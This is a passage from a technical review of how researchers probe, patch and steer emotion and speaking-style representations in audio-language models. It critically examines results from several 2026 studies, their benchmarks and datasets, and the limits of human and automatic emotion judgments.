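Suppose an audio-language model is more likely to answer "sad" for a weary reading of the Friday sentence and "happy" for a cheerful one. The researcher saves the model's activations from the cheerful reading and patches them into its run on the weary reading at a single layer and position.

A useful measure is how much of the difference between the two outputs the patch transfers:

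share transferred = (y_patched − y_weary) / (y_cheerful − y_weary)

Here y could be the score for "happy" minus the score for "sad". If y is −2 for the weary reading, 3 for the cheerful one and 1 after the patch, the patch transfers 60% of the difference. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the model carries the information its answer depends on.

The researcher should also patch in the other direction, from the weary reading into the cheerful one. A patch that disrupts the model might push every answer towards "sad", which would look like success in only one direction. Patching between two weary readings by different speakers is another useful control, because it should leave the answer unchanged.

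Patching is harder with speech than with text because a speaker's emotion affects the length of the recording. In Qwen2-Audio, a cheerful reading of 2.4 seconds gives about 60 vectors and a weary one of 3.6 seconds gives about 90, so most vectors have no exact counterpart. Researchers can avoid this problem by patching a text position after the recording, such as the last one before the answer. In a late layer, however, that position may already contain the chosen answer. A successful patch there shows that the model has reached a decision, but not where it processed the voice.

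Very little published work has patched emotion in speech models. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) describes experiments on two audio-language models, a Qwen model and Phi-4, with several contrasts in how a sentence is spoken, including questions versus statements and the emotions in CREMA-D. The main patch replaced the activation at the answer position in layer 26 of the Qwen model or layer 25 of Phi-4. Patches in opposite directions moved the output in opposite directions, whereas patching the same position in layer 1 had almost no effect.

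The layer-1 result is a weak control because the patch replaces an activation with one that is nearly identical. The text at the answer position is the same in both runs, and little information about the audio can have reached that position so early in the network.

Replacing all positions at the later layer had less consistent effects and sometimes moved the output in the wrong direction, possibly because recordings of different lengths don't line up. If the positions matched exactly, replacing all of them should reproduce the other recording's output.

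*Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* applies patching to generated speech. The model reads the same text in the same voice, once with a neutral reference clip and once with an emotional one, and the patch copies an internal value from one run to the other. The two runs can still diverge because each new speech token depends on the earlier ones. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) uses a related method to study how models combine audio with text. These two papers provide much less evidence for patching than exists for ablation and steering.

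### Steering generated speech

In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion-sensitive neurons in models that generate speech. They gave three models neutral recordings from ESD and asked for the same sentence in another emotion. They selected neurons using only the attempts in which an automatic classifier recognised the target emotion and no more than 15% of the words were wrong.

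The models were poor at this task even before steering. Qwen2.5-Omni produced the requested emotion in 25.1% of cases according to one automatic judge and 11.9% according to another. For anger, the first judge's figure was 0.13%. The table shows how both scores and the word error rate changed as the researchers amplified the neurons more strongly.

| Strength | Change, first judge | Change, second judge | Word error rate |
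|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 19.0% |
| Weakest | +0.8 | +0.4 | 19.3% |
| Second weakest | +2.0 | +1.1 | 20.7% |
| α = 1 | +4.3 | +3.6 | 29.7% |
| α = 2 | +8.9 | +20.7 | 203.7% |

At α = 2, the model added so many words that there were twice as many errors as words in the original. The large gain on the second judge is therefore of little use. The smaller gains are better evidence, since they grew steadily while the words stayed nearly intact. The error rate comes from the text the model writes alongside its speech, so it would miss mispronounced words.

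Amplifying random neurons at α = 1 changed the emotion scores by at most about half a point but raised the word error rate to 22.5%. About a third of the additional errors could therefore come from any change of this size. Adding a constant to the gates or keeping them above a minimum worked less consistently across emotions than multiplying them. Switching off the neurons identified for the target emotion made that emotion less likely, which supports the view that the model uses them.

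Twenty listeners compared steered and normal speech at α = 1. They thought the steered clip better matched the target emotion in 62% of comparisons and preferred the normal clip in 27%. The preference was clearest for happiness (69%) and weakest for anger (54%). For speakers who were not in the selection data, the gain for anger remained strong, but the gain for happiness almost disappeared.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the neurons for producing emotion were concentrated in layers 11 to 15, whereas those for recognising it were concentrated in layers 0, 6–8 and 19–22, so the model may use partly different neurons for the two tasks. The researchers also repeated the search in the module that turns the language model's output into speech, but steering had almost no effect there. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, steering had little effect even in the language model.

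### Readable but only partly steerable emotion in Moshi

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (October 2026), Pulak Kuli compared probing and steering in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. He calculated emotion directions by forcing Moshi to output 800 real recordings of each emotion from ESD.

Probes could classify emotion from the same kind of activations. They used 60 recordings per emotion and were tested on unseen speakers. Accuracy across all five categories was highest at layer 10, at 0.607 (chance is 0.2). A probe for only anger, happiness and surprise reached 0.678 at layer 24 (chance is 0.333).

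Kuli then added the directions to layers 0, 8 and 24 while Moshi read 720 sentences with neutral content. At layer 0, the added vector was 30% as long as a typical activation, and it was shorter in the deeper layers. An automatic classifier gave each clip a probability for every emotion, and Kuli compared these probabilities with the average for real speech.

| Target | Real speech | Steered speech | Share of real score | Strongest other emotion | Word error rate |
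|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.717 | 0.177 | 25% | Happiness, 0.328 | 32.2% |
| Happiness | 0.633 | 0.481 | 76% | Surprise, 0.276 | 61.8% |
| Sadness | 0.448 | 0.650 | 145% | Happiness, 0.037 | 51.4% |
| Surprise | 0.458 | 0.136 | 30% | Happiness, 0.463 | 71.5% |

Without steering, the word error rate was 24.3%. Steering towards anger or surprise mostly produced speech that the classifier labelled happy. When Moshi chose its own words in conversation, the share for anger was almost the same (26%), while the share for sadness was 70%. Those results come from few clips, because most replies were too short to score.

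The 145% figure doesn't mean that Moshi sounded sadder than real people, because the classifier considered many of the real sad recordings neutral. Kuli also excluded steered clips with less than 1.5 seconds of speech but didn't apply this rule to the real ones. Another set of real recordings, to which he did apply it, scored 0.720 for sadness and 0.791 for anger. By that standard, steering still worked much better for sadness (90%) than for anger (22%).

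Steering with each of four random directions of the same length had little effect. The probability of "neutral" stayed between 0.526 and 0.601, compared with 0.599 without steering, while the emotion directions lowered it to 0.134 or less. The change in emotion was therefore not just a result of disturbing the activations. However, a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space may barely overlap with the few directions along which activations normally vary. A direction calculated from shuffled emotion labels would be a stricter control.

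### Why the probe succeeded where steering failed

The emotion directions suggest an explanation. Kuli split the ten speakers into two groups and calculated the directions separately for each, so that shared voices couldn't make the directions similar. He then compared the two groups' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The anger directions from the two groups of speakers had a similarity of 0.65, while anger in one group and surprise in the other had a similarity of 0.60. The two happiness directions had a similarity of 0.60, and happiness and surprise had a similarity of 0.59. Anger and happiness directions were thus barely closer to the same emotion in the other group than to surprise. For sadness, the similarity between the two groups was 0.58 higher than its similarity to any other emotion, and sadness was the only emotion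 that steering reproduced well.

A probe can separate anger from happiness even when their directions from neutral speech are similar. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents excitement and the second distinguishes anger from happiness, with neutral speech at (0, 0), anger at (3, 1) and happiness at (3, −1). A probe can separate the two emotions perfectly by the sign of the second entry. But their directions from neutral have a cosine similarity of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and steering towards anger adds three times as much to the excitement entry as to the entry that distinguishes anger from happiness.

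Removing the shared part might seem to solve the problem. Kuli calculated the main direction s that the four emotion directions had in common, and kept only a fraction β of each emotion direction's component along it:

v(β) = v − (1 − β)(v·s)s

He rescaled the result to the original length before adding it to Moshi's activations. In the small example, keeping half of the shared part turns anger into (1.5, 1), so a larger share of the added vector is specific to anger. Keeping none turns it into (0, 1), which has no excitement component.

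| Shared part kept | Anger score when steering to anger | Happiness score when steering to anger | Surprise score when steering to surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.184 | 0.334 | 0.139 |
| Half | 0.288 | 0.162 | 0.044 |
| None | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.031 |

Removing half of the part that the emotion directions share helped with anger, and the word error rate fell from 32.2% to 22.6%. Removing all of it left almost no anger, presumably because the shared part also makes angry speech sound aroused. Any removal made surprise worse. The sadness score stayed between 0.644 and 0.701 throughout, as expected for a direction that shares little with the others.

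Moshi's output stage causes part of the problem. When Kuli passed real recordings through it, the average anger score fell from 0.791 to 0.315, while happiness kept 85% of its score. Steering towards anger reached 56% of the 0.315 score. This loss doesn't explain the failure for surprise, which kept 77% of its score. All these figures come from one automatic classifier and a compressed version of Moshi, without human listeners.

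### How interventions can mislead

An intervention can push activations outside the range that later layers normally receive and make the model behave in ways no real recording would cause. The risk is greatest with strong steering, as the extra words at α = 2 suggest. Setting neurons to zero can have the same effect. If a neuron's gate is close to 2 in every recording, later layers may depend on that constant contribution, and removing it could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to emotion.

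Researchers can replace the neuron's value with its average over all emotions, which removes the differences between emotions but keeps the constant part. This might avoid much of the 35-point loss in Audio Flamingo 3. They can also check whether the changed activations are further from the average than those of real recordings. Patching is safer because the new activations come from a real recording, although their combination with the rest of the run may still be unusual.

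The opposite error is to conclude that the model doesn't use something because removing it has no effect. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to make the model answer "angry". Switching off only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately would wrongly dismiss both. Switching them off together would show that the model uses them.

Speech models may well have this kind of redundancy. Zhao and colleagues repeated their neuron selection for generated speech, using human judgements instead of the automatic classifier to decide which attempts had succeeded. Only about 21% of the selected neurons were the same, but steering still raised the match to the target emotion by 3.2 points on the first judge, compared with 4.3 with the original selection. The model evidently has more neurons that can influence emotion than any one selection finds.

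A direction that can steer the output may not be one the model normally uses, because a large enough change along it could affect the output through a pathway that plays no part in ordinary speech. Researchers can measure how far unaltered activations lie along the direction and test whether this predicts the model's output. They can then erase the direction from the activations. If steering works but erasure changes nothing, the model probably relies on other information, or can switch to it when the direction is erased.

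The emotion-sensitive neurons in the recognition study pass part of this test, because switching them off and amplifying them had opposite effects. Kuli didn't run this test on Moshi. He removed the shared direction from the vectors he added, but not from Moshi's own activations, so his experiments don't show whether Moshi can sound angry without that direction.

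## Checking findings against the model's answers and human listeners

A claim about a model's activations is testable when it predicts how the model will respond to particular recordings. If a layer carries information about the speaker's anger and the model uses it, replacing a neutral reading of a sentence with an angry one should make the model more likely to answer "angry".

A stricter test compares recordings that share a label. Suppose a probe assigns a high probability of anger to 50 of 100 angry recordings and a lower probability to the other 50. If the model relies on the information the probe detects, it should answer "angry" more often for the first 50. This pattern wouldn't prove that the model uses that information, since clearer acting would help both the probe and the model, but its absence would be evidence against the claim.

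### Asking the model

A forced-choice question, such as "Is the speaker angry, happy, sad or neutral?", is easy to score and has a known chance level, here 25%. But the list suggests answers that the model might never give on its own. An open question, such as "How does the speaker sound?", avoids this, but researchers then have to decide whether "irritated" counts as "angry" and "calm" as "neutral", and they should do so before they see the answers. Asking both questions about the same recordings is better than asking either alone, because a model may pick "angry" from a list yet never mention the tone in its own description.

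The answer format can also affect whether an intervention seems to work. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, tested Qwen2-Audio on recordings paired with written text that contradicted the voice. When the model answered freely, they stopped every word it generated from drawing on the contradictory text in layers 10 to 21. The share of answers naming the false emotion fell from 100% to 38%, with a wide margin of error (21% to 57%). In multiple choice, they cut the link between the text and the answer position, and nothing changed.

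They conclude that multiple-choice benchmarks may miss the effects of such interventions. However, the two tests blocked different positions. When they blocked every position after the contradictory text, multiple-choice accuracy for the emotion in the voice rose from 0% to 53%, but the model's score on a check of its general ability at the task fell from 100% to 37%. The choice of positions therefore explains at least part of the difference.

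Shuffling the options for every recording, as Zhao and colleagues did in their study of emotion-sensitive neurons, keeps a habit of picking one letter or number from favouring an emotion. It doesn't correct for a habit of picking a particular word, such as "neutral". *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* therefore compares each model's accuracy with a baseline calculated from its own answers:

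expected accuracy = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ

Here pᵢ is how often the model gives answer i, and qᵢ is how often i is the correct answer. For example, 60% of recordings might be neutral and a model might answer "neutral" 80% of the time, with the rest of the labels and answers spread evenly over three other emotions. If the model's answers are unrelated to the recordings, it will still be right about 51% of the time.

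Models also refuse to answer, give answers that aren't on the list or fail to process the audio. When Banerjee and colleagues tested SALMONN on identifying the speaker's gender, about a fifth of its answers weren't among the options. It scored 60.0% when those answers were left out. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers, which always yields a valid choice, it scored 45.3%, below the 50% expected by chance. Papers should report how many answers failed, and accuracy with and without them.

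### Controlling for the words

A correct answer may come from the words alone, so researchers need to know how well the model would do without the voice. *Represented but Ignored* compares three conditions. The model gets only a transcript, a transcript with a written note on how the speaker said it, or the recording. The share of the possible improvement that the recording delivers is

(accuracy with recording − accuracy with transcript) / (accuracy with note − accuracy with transcript)

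If accuracy is 30% for the transcript, 90% with the note and 50% for the recording, the share is one third. The study used this measure to distinguish three kinds of failure: the audio encoder loses the information, the language model represents the wrong category, or it represents the right category but doesn't express it in the answer.

The study tested 11 combinations of model and contrast, such as question versus statement or happy versus sad. The late layers carried the right category in eight, but the recording still helped less than the written note in seven. Phi-4 was an exception for emotion because its encoder lost much of the information when the words were held fixed.

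The researchers applied the model's own output step to the late layers and compared the resulting scores for words such as "angry" and "neutral". They measured how reliably these scores ranked recordings of one category above those of the other. A good ranking doesn't guarantee good answers. Suppose the score for "angry" minus the score for "neutral" is −1 for every angry recording and −3 for every neutral one. The ranking is perfect, but the model always answers "neutral". Adding 2 to the score for "angry" would correct every answer. A gap between the ranking and the answers may therefore reflect only a fixed bias toward one answer, rather than unused information.

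*Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) measures how much the voice contributes in two ways. It compares accuracy on the original recording with accuracy on synthetic readings of its transcript, and it measures how much adding the recording to the transcript helps. The two methods have different weaknesses, since synthetic speech differs from natural speech in other ways, while a written transcript may distract the model.

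Researchers tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks about properties of a whole recording, including emotion, speaker identity and background sounds.

| | Accuracy on original | Gain over synthetic reading | Gain from adding recording to transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 19 open models | 46.7% | 9.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 27.7 points | 23.8 points |

The strongest test uses speech whose tone contradicts its words, because the model's answer then shows which it followed. Researchers should also check that the model can recognise the emotion when the words give no help. Banerjee and colleagues found that models followed the text in 78% of conflicts on average. Qwen2-Audio could clearly recognise emotion from audio alone, naming it correctly in 54.1% of cases, but Phi-4 was correct in only 13.5%, when guessing would give 12.5%. Phi-4's preference for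 text may simply mean that it couldn't recognise the emotion in the voice.

### LISTEN: matching, neutral and contradictory words

The LISTEN benchmark has 7,939 questions in four conditions. In the first, speakers read neutral sentences with different emotions. In the second, the words and voice express the same emotion. The third uses sarcastic television dialogue, in which the words and voice conflict, and the fourth has only sounds such as laughs and sighs. In the first three conditions, the models answer from the transcript, the recording or both.

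The table shows accuracy from the recording alone, followed by accuracy with the transcript added.

| Model | Neutral words | Matching words | Conflicting words | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0 / 19.8 | 36.6 / 38.6 | 38.5 / 39.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3 / 25.3 | 42.4 / 43.1 | 37.4 / 39.1 | 21.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 / 15.2 | 36.0 / 36.0 | 36.0 / 36.0 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 / 24.6 | 30.7 / 38.9 | 35.8 / 38.0 | 18.0 |
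| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 / 41.7 | 37.6 / 40.2 | 36.9 / 42.6 | 15.7 |
| Always the most common emotion | 16.9 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

The best evidence that words dominate is Qwen2.5-Omni's result for neutral sentences. With the recording alone, it called 38% of angry readings angry and 48% neutral. With the transcript added, it called 11% of the same readings angry and 76% neutral. The wording of the question also changed, which may have contributed to the shift. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved when it got the transcript, so not every model shows this effect.

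The conflict condition provides limited evidence because only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat the 39.0% score from always choosing the most common emotion. If the condition's 381 questions are split evenly between the three kinds of input, Gemini's lead is about five answers. The models often answered "ridicule" or "frustration", which suggests that they detected the sarcasm but couldn't identify the emotion behind it.

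Laughs and sighs contain no words, so low accuracy on them can't show that words dominate the models' answers. The models mostly answered "neutral", which may reflect a general tendency to give that answer, an inability to interpret these sounds, or both.

LISTEN's labels are also a weak guide to what the words alone express. When words and voice supposedly match, the benchmark uses the recording's label as the correct answer for the transcript too, but people assigned many of these labels after hearing the speech. "Somebody please call 911" thus has the label "happiness" even when the question concerns only the words. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* used a text-only model to judge the words in 651 such questions as positive, neutral or negative, and the results agreed with LISTEN's labels only 36.9% of the time. Low scores on the transcripts therefore don't show that models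 misunderstand them.

All the models in the table date from 2025. The voice contributes much more in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the models in the table no longer represent the best available systems. However, the percentages are not directly comparable because the tasks differ.

### CREMA-ASIS: 77,559 clips that cross voice and words

*When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* introduces CREMA-ASIS, a synthetic dataset large enough for training as well as testing. It combines five emotions in the voice (happy, sad, angry, disgusted and neutral) with three sentiments in the words (positive, neutral and negative). The voices come from the 91 actors of CREMA-D, and the words come from 6,466 Reddit comments that GPT-4o screened for sentiment and suitability. The text-to-speech model IndexTTS2 then read the comments, imitating the voice and emotion of an actor's recording.

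| Voice and words | All clips | Test clips |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed, such as an angry voice with positive words | 21,994 | 1,574 |
| In agreement | 22,706 | 1,619 |
| At least one is neutral | 32,859 | 2,686 |
| Total | 77,559 | 5,879 |

The 14 actors and the sentences in the test clips don't appear in the training data. The balance isn't perfect, but knowing the sentiment of the words gives no advantage in guessing the emotion, because "angry" is the most common emotion for all three sentiments in the test set. Always guessing "angry" is right 24.7% of the time.

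The researchers asked each model to name the emotion in the voice and the sentiment of the words in the same reply. Before further training, the models rarely named an emotion and a sentiment that disagreed. The table shows how often the models got both right when the voice was angry.

| Words | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 88% | 74% | 88% |
| Neutral | 0% | 0% | 2% |
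| Positive | 2% | 27% | 44% |

Angry voices were the easiest of the opposed cases. No model correctly identified a disgusted voice when the words were positive. When the words were neutral but the voice wasn't, the models mostly answered "neutral" to both questions.

A fourth model, GPT-audio-mini, named the vocal emotion correctly in only 17.4% of clips. It failed to process 928 clips, which counted as errors. The researchers suggest that these failures may be the main reason for its low score, but leaving those clips out raises its accuracy only to about 21%. Even if it had answered all 928 correctly, it would have reached 33%, still below the other three models.

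The researchers then fine-tuned the three open models with LoRA on CREMA-ASIS and original recordings from CREMA-D and MELD. They trained linear probes on activations averaged over time, both before and after fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy for the emotion in the voice.

| | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, before | 35.6% | 42.1% | 42.6% |
| Model's answers, after | 78.3% | 75.2% | 75.1% |
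| Probe on encoder, before | 75.4% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Probe on last language-model layer, before | 58.7% | 67.5% | 66.6% |
| Probe on last language-model layer, after | 75.4% | 66.5% | 73.2% |

Qwen2-Audio's answers improved by 42.7 points, while the probe on its last layer improved by 16.8. The largest gain for any probe was 17.4 points, at layer 25 of the same model. Kimi-Audio's answers improved by 33.1 points, although the probe on its last layer fell by 1.0. Sentiment probes usually changed by less than 2.5 points, and the models still transcribed speech as well as before.

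After training, the models' answers were about as accurate as probes on their encoders had been before training. In Kimi-Audio, training barely changed the accuracy of probes on the encoder and projector, so the improvement in its answers must come from how the language model processes their output. This fits the idea that the information was already present before training but the models didn't use it.

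### Other reasons why the answers improved

The comparison between probes and answers was unfair to the untrained models. The probe chose between the five emotions in CREMA-ASIS and was trained on tens of thousands of labelled clips. The models had to choose from eight emotions, including fear, surprise and calm, which were never correct on this dataset. Training could raise their accuracy just by teaching them which labels to use. For example, disgusted voices make up 17.6% of the test clips, so a model that had hardly ever answered "disgust" could gain up to 17.6 points by learning when to use that label.

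The sentiment answers indicate how large such effects might be. The untrained models clearly used the words, but training also raised their sentiment accuracy.

| | Sentiment answers, before | Sentiment answers, after | Change in last-layer sentiment probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 66.9% | 87.6% | +2.5 points |
| Kimi-Audio | 72.2% | 89.6% | −7.6 points |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 78.0% | 90.2% | +2.3 points |

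Answers improved by 12 to 21 points while the probes improved little or not at all, as with vocal emotion. The models more likely learned how this dataset separates neutral from positive or negative than began using words they had been ignoring. The gain for vocal emotion was larger in every model, at 32 to 43 points, but some of it probably has the same cause.

Prompt format also affects scores, especially Kimi-Audio's. On MELD it scored only 34.2% before training, which the researchers attribute to asking for the name of the emotion instead of a letter, as Kimi-Audio's developers had done. After training it scored 53.6%, while the other two models gained less than two points. Some of Kimi-Audio's improvement on CREMA-ASIS could also come from learning the format.

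Tests on other recordings also suggest that much of the improvement is specific to CREMA-ASIS. On the LISTEN questions about the voice, Qwen2-Audio's score rose from 51.5% to 57.0% and Audio Flamingo 3's from 60.7% to 62.0%. Kimi-Audio's score fell from 51.6% to 48.1%, perhaps because its developers had trained it on some of the corpora in LISTEN and the new training weakened what it had learned from them. The models may also have learned quirks of the synthetic voices.

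Kimi-Audio's change of −1.0 points depends on where the probe reads the activations. When the probe read the last position of the same layer instead of the average over the sequence, its accuracy rose from 70.3% to 75.2% after training, matching the accuracy of the trained model's answers. Training may have moved information about the voice to the last position, which the model answers from, and averaging over the whole sequence would dilute that information. The last position may also contain the answer itself, in which case the probe improved because the answers did.

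The other complication is that, according to the paper, an extra module follows Kimi-Audio's last language-model layer. In a repeat with five random seeds, probe accuracy after training was 65.4% in that last layer but 75.9% in the first layer of the module. If the module receives only the last layer's output, that layer must still have contained the information in a form the probe couldn't read. If the module also draws on earlier layers, its higher accuracy doesn't show whether the last layer kept the information. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the language model and the module, but they didn't test this.

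Peng and colleagues tested the question-format explanation more directly. They used recordings that aren't in their benchmarks to train LoRA matrices in the layers of Gemma-4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni where probes became less accurate. Across 11 tasks, answers improved by about 27 points in both models, while the probe on the final layer improved by only 6.7 and 11.0 points.

They then switched the matrices on at only the audio positions or only the text positions. Learning the question format should mainly affect the text positions. For the tasks about whole recordings, the audio positions alone gave 76% of the improvement in Gemma-4 and 68% in Qwen2.5-Omni, while the text positions alone gave 22% and 27%. Most of the gain therefore came from processing the sound differently. Running the same test on the models trained with CREMA-ASIS would show how much of their gain comes from the format. Offering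 those models only the five relevant emotions when testing them before training would also make the baseline fairer.

### Human agreement as a limit

If listeners can't agree on the emotion in a recording, a model's answer may differ from the label and still be as reasonable. How much this disagreement limits a score depends on where the label comes from.

Suppose three out of five listeners call a clip angry and two call it disgusted. A model that answers "angry" matches the majority, but agrees with a randomly chosen listener from the group only 60% of the time. Most of another five listeners might have chosen disgust. Even a perfect model of listeners in general would therefore sometimes disagree with the majority of a small group.

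Agreement between listeners doesn't limit accuracy in the same way when the label is the emotion the actor intended. A model can learn an acting habit that listeners miss, and so predict the label more accurately than they do. This wouldn't show that the model recognizes emotion as people do.

CREMA-ASIS checked its labels with a small listening test. Three people heard 150 test clips, ten for each combination of voice and words, without seeing the labels. They rated how positive the voice sounded and chose an emotion. Their majority choice matched the intended emotion in 64.6% of clips. With so few clips, the true figure could be between about 57% and 72%.

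The agreement between the raters, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54. This measure compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If raters chose all five emotions equally often, two raters would disagree on 80% of the clips by chance, and an alpha of 0.54 would mean they agreed on about 63%.

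Two of the three raters co-wrote the paper. They didn't know the labels of individual clips, but they knew how the dataset was made and which emotions to expect. The third rater's answers were consistent with theirs, which is reassuring, but one outside rater is not a substitute for an independent panel.

The raters had the most trouble with neutral and disgusted voices. Listeners in the original CREMA-D study confused similar emotions, even though they could also see the actors' faces. The ambiguity may therefore come from the acting rather than the synthesis. The same raters could judge the actors' original recordings to measure how much emotion the synthesis lost.

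The fine-tuned models' accuracy of 75% to 78% is higher than the raters' 64.6%, but the models had trained on the intended labels and the raters had not, so the gap doesn't show that the models are better at recognizing emotion. The words may also have influenced the raters, as they do in everyday life. A fairer comparison would measure how often each listener agrees with the majority of the others, and how often the model agrees with that same majority. It would also do this separately for clips on which the listeners mostly agree, since errors there are harder to excuse.

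### Automatic classifiers as judges of generated speech

When a model generates speech, researchers have to assess how it sounds. Hiring people to listen to thousands of clips is expensive, so most steering studies use an emotion classifier instead. These classifiers are also speech models and can share the weaknesses of the models they evaluate.

Errors by the classifier can hide an effect or create one. Suppose it recognises 40% of clips that sound sad to people and wrongly labels 5% of the others as sad. If steering raises the true share of sad-sounding clips from 10% to 50%, the classifier's figure rises only from 8.5% to 22.5%. As long as its error rates stay the same,

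measured gain = (hit rate − false alarm rate) × true gain

Here that is 0.35 × 40, or 14 points. If the classifier recognised 90% of angry clips with the same rate of false alarms, equally successful steering towards anger would show a gain of 34 points. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model controls anger better than sadness. Steering can also change the error rates, for instance if it distorts the voice in a way that the classifier mistakes for anger.

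The CREMA-ASIS researchers met this problem when they used a Whisper-based classifier to remove clips with the wrong emotion. It often labelled sad voices as neutral and rarely labelled a clip sad. Even when it did, the clip often didn't sound clearly sad to the researchers. They kept clips meant to be sad if the classifier labelled them sad or neutral, and clips meant to express disgust if it labelled them surprised or neutral. Such a filter can remove a cheerful voice from the sad clips, but it can't confirm that the remaining ones sound sad.

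Classifiers may also base their labels on the words rather than the tone of voice. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) gives the example of "Well done—now we're both trapped" in an angry voice, which a Whisper-based classifier labels happy. The paper argues that classifiers built on HuBERT and WavLM also handle such conflicts poorly because those models' activations mix the sounds of words with the tone of voice. One example can't show how often this happens, but the concern is realistic because words affected valence predictions in Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' experiments. Steering studies can reduce the problem by using neutral sentences.

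There is little evidence on how well these classifiers agree with listeners about generated speech, and it is mostly indirect. In Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues' steering study, one classifier detected the requested emotion about twice as often as the other in the same unsteered clips, so at least one must often have been wrong. Both classifiers and the listeners agreed on the direction of the steering effect, but this doesn't show whether they agreed on individual clips. In the IndexTTS2 study, listeners heard a clear difference between selected and random features, but the automatic scores barely differed. The classifier in the Moshi study labelled many real sad recordings as neutral.

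Audio-language models can also judge whether a reply suits the speaker's emotion. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tests this in stages. The models judge the reply from the recording, name the emotion in each turn of the conversation, and judge the reply again with the correct emotion written out. In a further test, they receive the emotions they named themselves. If a model judges well with its own written labels but badly from the recording alone, it can recognise the emotion but doesn't use it when judging the reply.

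Researchers who use an automatic classifier to judge emotion should check it on a random sample of their own clips, including unsteered clips and clips steered in random directions. Several listeners should rate these clips without knowing which is which. The researchers can then estimate the classifier's hit and false alarm rates for each emotion and use them to correct the results for the remaining clips. If a classifier helped to choose the neurons or the steering strength, a different one should score the final speech, because the selection will have favoured clips that benefit from the first one's errors.

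## A worked case: speaking style traced through four audio models

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru and colleagues followed speaking style from the audio encoder to the model's answer. They conclude that audio models represent how a person speaks but often fail to use it. Their data support this well for one model, Qwen2-Audio, but their explanations have weaker support.

### Models, recordings and probes

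The study compares four models. It uses only the encoder of Whisper large-v2, as a baseline trained on transcripts. Qwen2-Audio answers in text, and Qwen2.5-Omni answers in text and speech. The fourth model, Chroma, replies in a voice cloned from a reference clip. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Chroma's two main parts. The Reasoner takes in the user's speech and writes the reply as text. A speech generator, made up of a 16-layer Backbone and a small decoder, then turns the Reasoner's activations into speech in the cloned voice.

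The recordings come from the read part of the Expresso dataset. In *EXPRESSO*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2023) had four speakers each read every line of their script in seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. A probe therefore can't identify the style from the words. The speakers had different scripts apart from a few shared phrases, so testing a probe on a new speaker also tests it almost entirely on new sentences.

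Koduru and colleagues computed CKA on pairs of recordings of the same sentence by the same speaker in two different styles. They had 31,896 pairs, or about 1,500 for each of the 21 combinations of styles. They also trained a logistic regression probe at each layer on averaged activations from three speakers and tested it on the fourth, holding out each speaker in turn. Chance accuracy was 14.3%.

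Speaking style overlaps only partly with emotion. Happy and sad are emotions, and default is close to the neutral label in other corpora. Whispering and enunciating are manners of speaking that can go with any emotion. The read recordings include no anger, fear or disgust. A probe that always recognised whispered, laughing and enunciated speech could reach 83% accuracy overall with only 70% on the other four styles. A separate score for happy versus sad would be better evidence about emotion.

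### What the probes found at each stage

| Where the probe reads | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoder layer tested | 83.5% | 82.0% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Projector | – | 78.5% | 81.3% | – |
| Start of language model (Chroma: Backbone) | – | 78.5% | 81.2% | 57.2% |
| Middle of the same part | – | 79.1% | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Last layer tested | 81.6% | 78.7% | 73.6% | 59.5% |

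Probes easily decode speaking style from the late encoder layers of all four models. In Qwen2-Audio's language model, accuracy stays between 78% and 80%, while in Qwen2.5-Omni it gradually declines. In Chroma, accuracy falls sharply between the encoder and the Backbone, recovers, and falls again in the speech decoder. The encoder result is convincing because the probes were tested on both new speakers and new sentences.

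In the paper's detailed figures, Whisper's accuracy peaks at layer 24 and falls nearly two points by the last layer, although the paper describes it as rising steadily from about 51% in the first layer to 83% in the last. With only four speakers, one of them could easily account for a difference of this size.

Some of the accuracy may reflect the length of the recordings. Expresso contains 116 minutes of enunciated reading but only 74 minutes of happy reading, although the speakers read largely the same lines. If the averages included Whisper's padding, which the paper doesn't specify, the probe could identify slow styles by how much of the average came from speech rather than padding. Slow speech is a real acoustic cue, but a probe that detected only duration would be much less interesting.

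The flat profile in Qwen2-Audio also doesn't establish whether the model uses speaking style in its answer. Koduru and colleagues probed the language model only at the audio positions, where style can remain readable through every layer even if no later position uses it. The model generates its answer from the text positions that follow, which the study didn't probe.

### Whisper's high CKA

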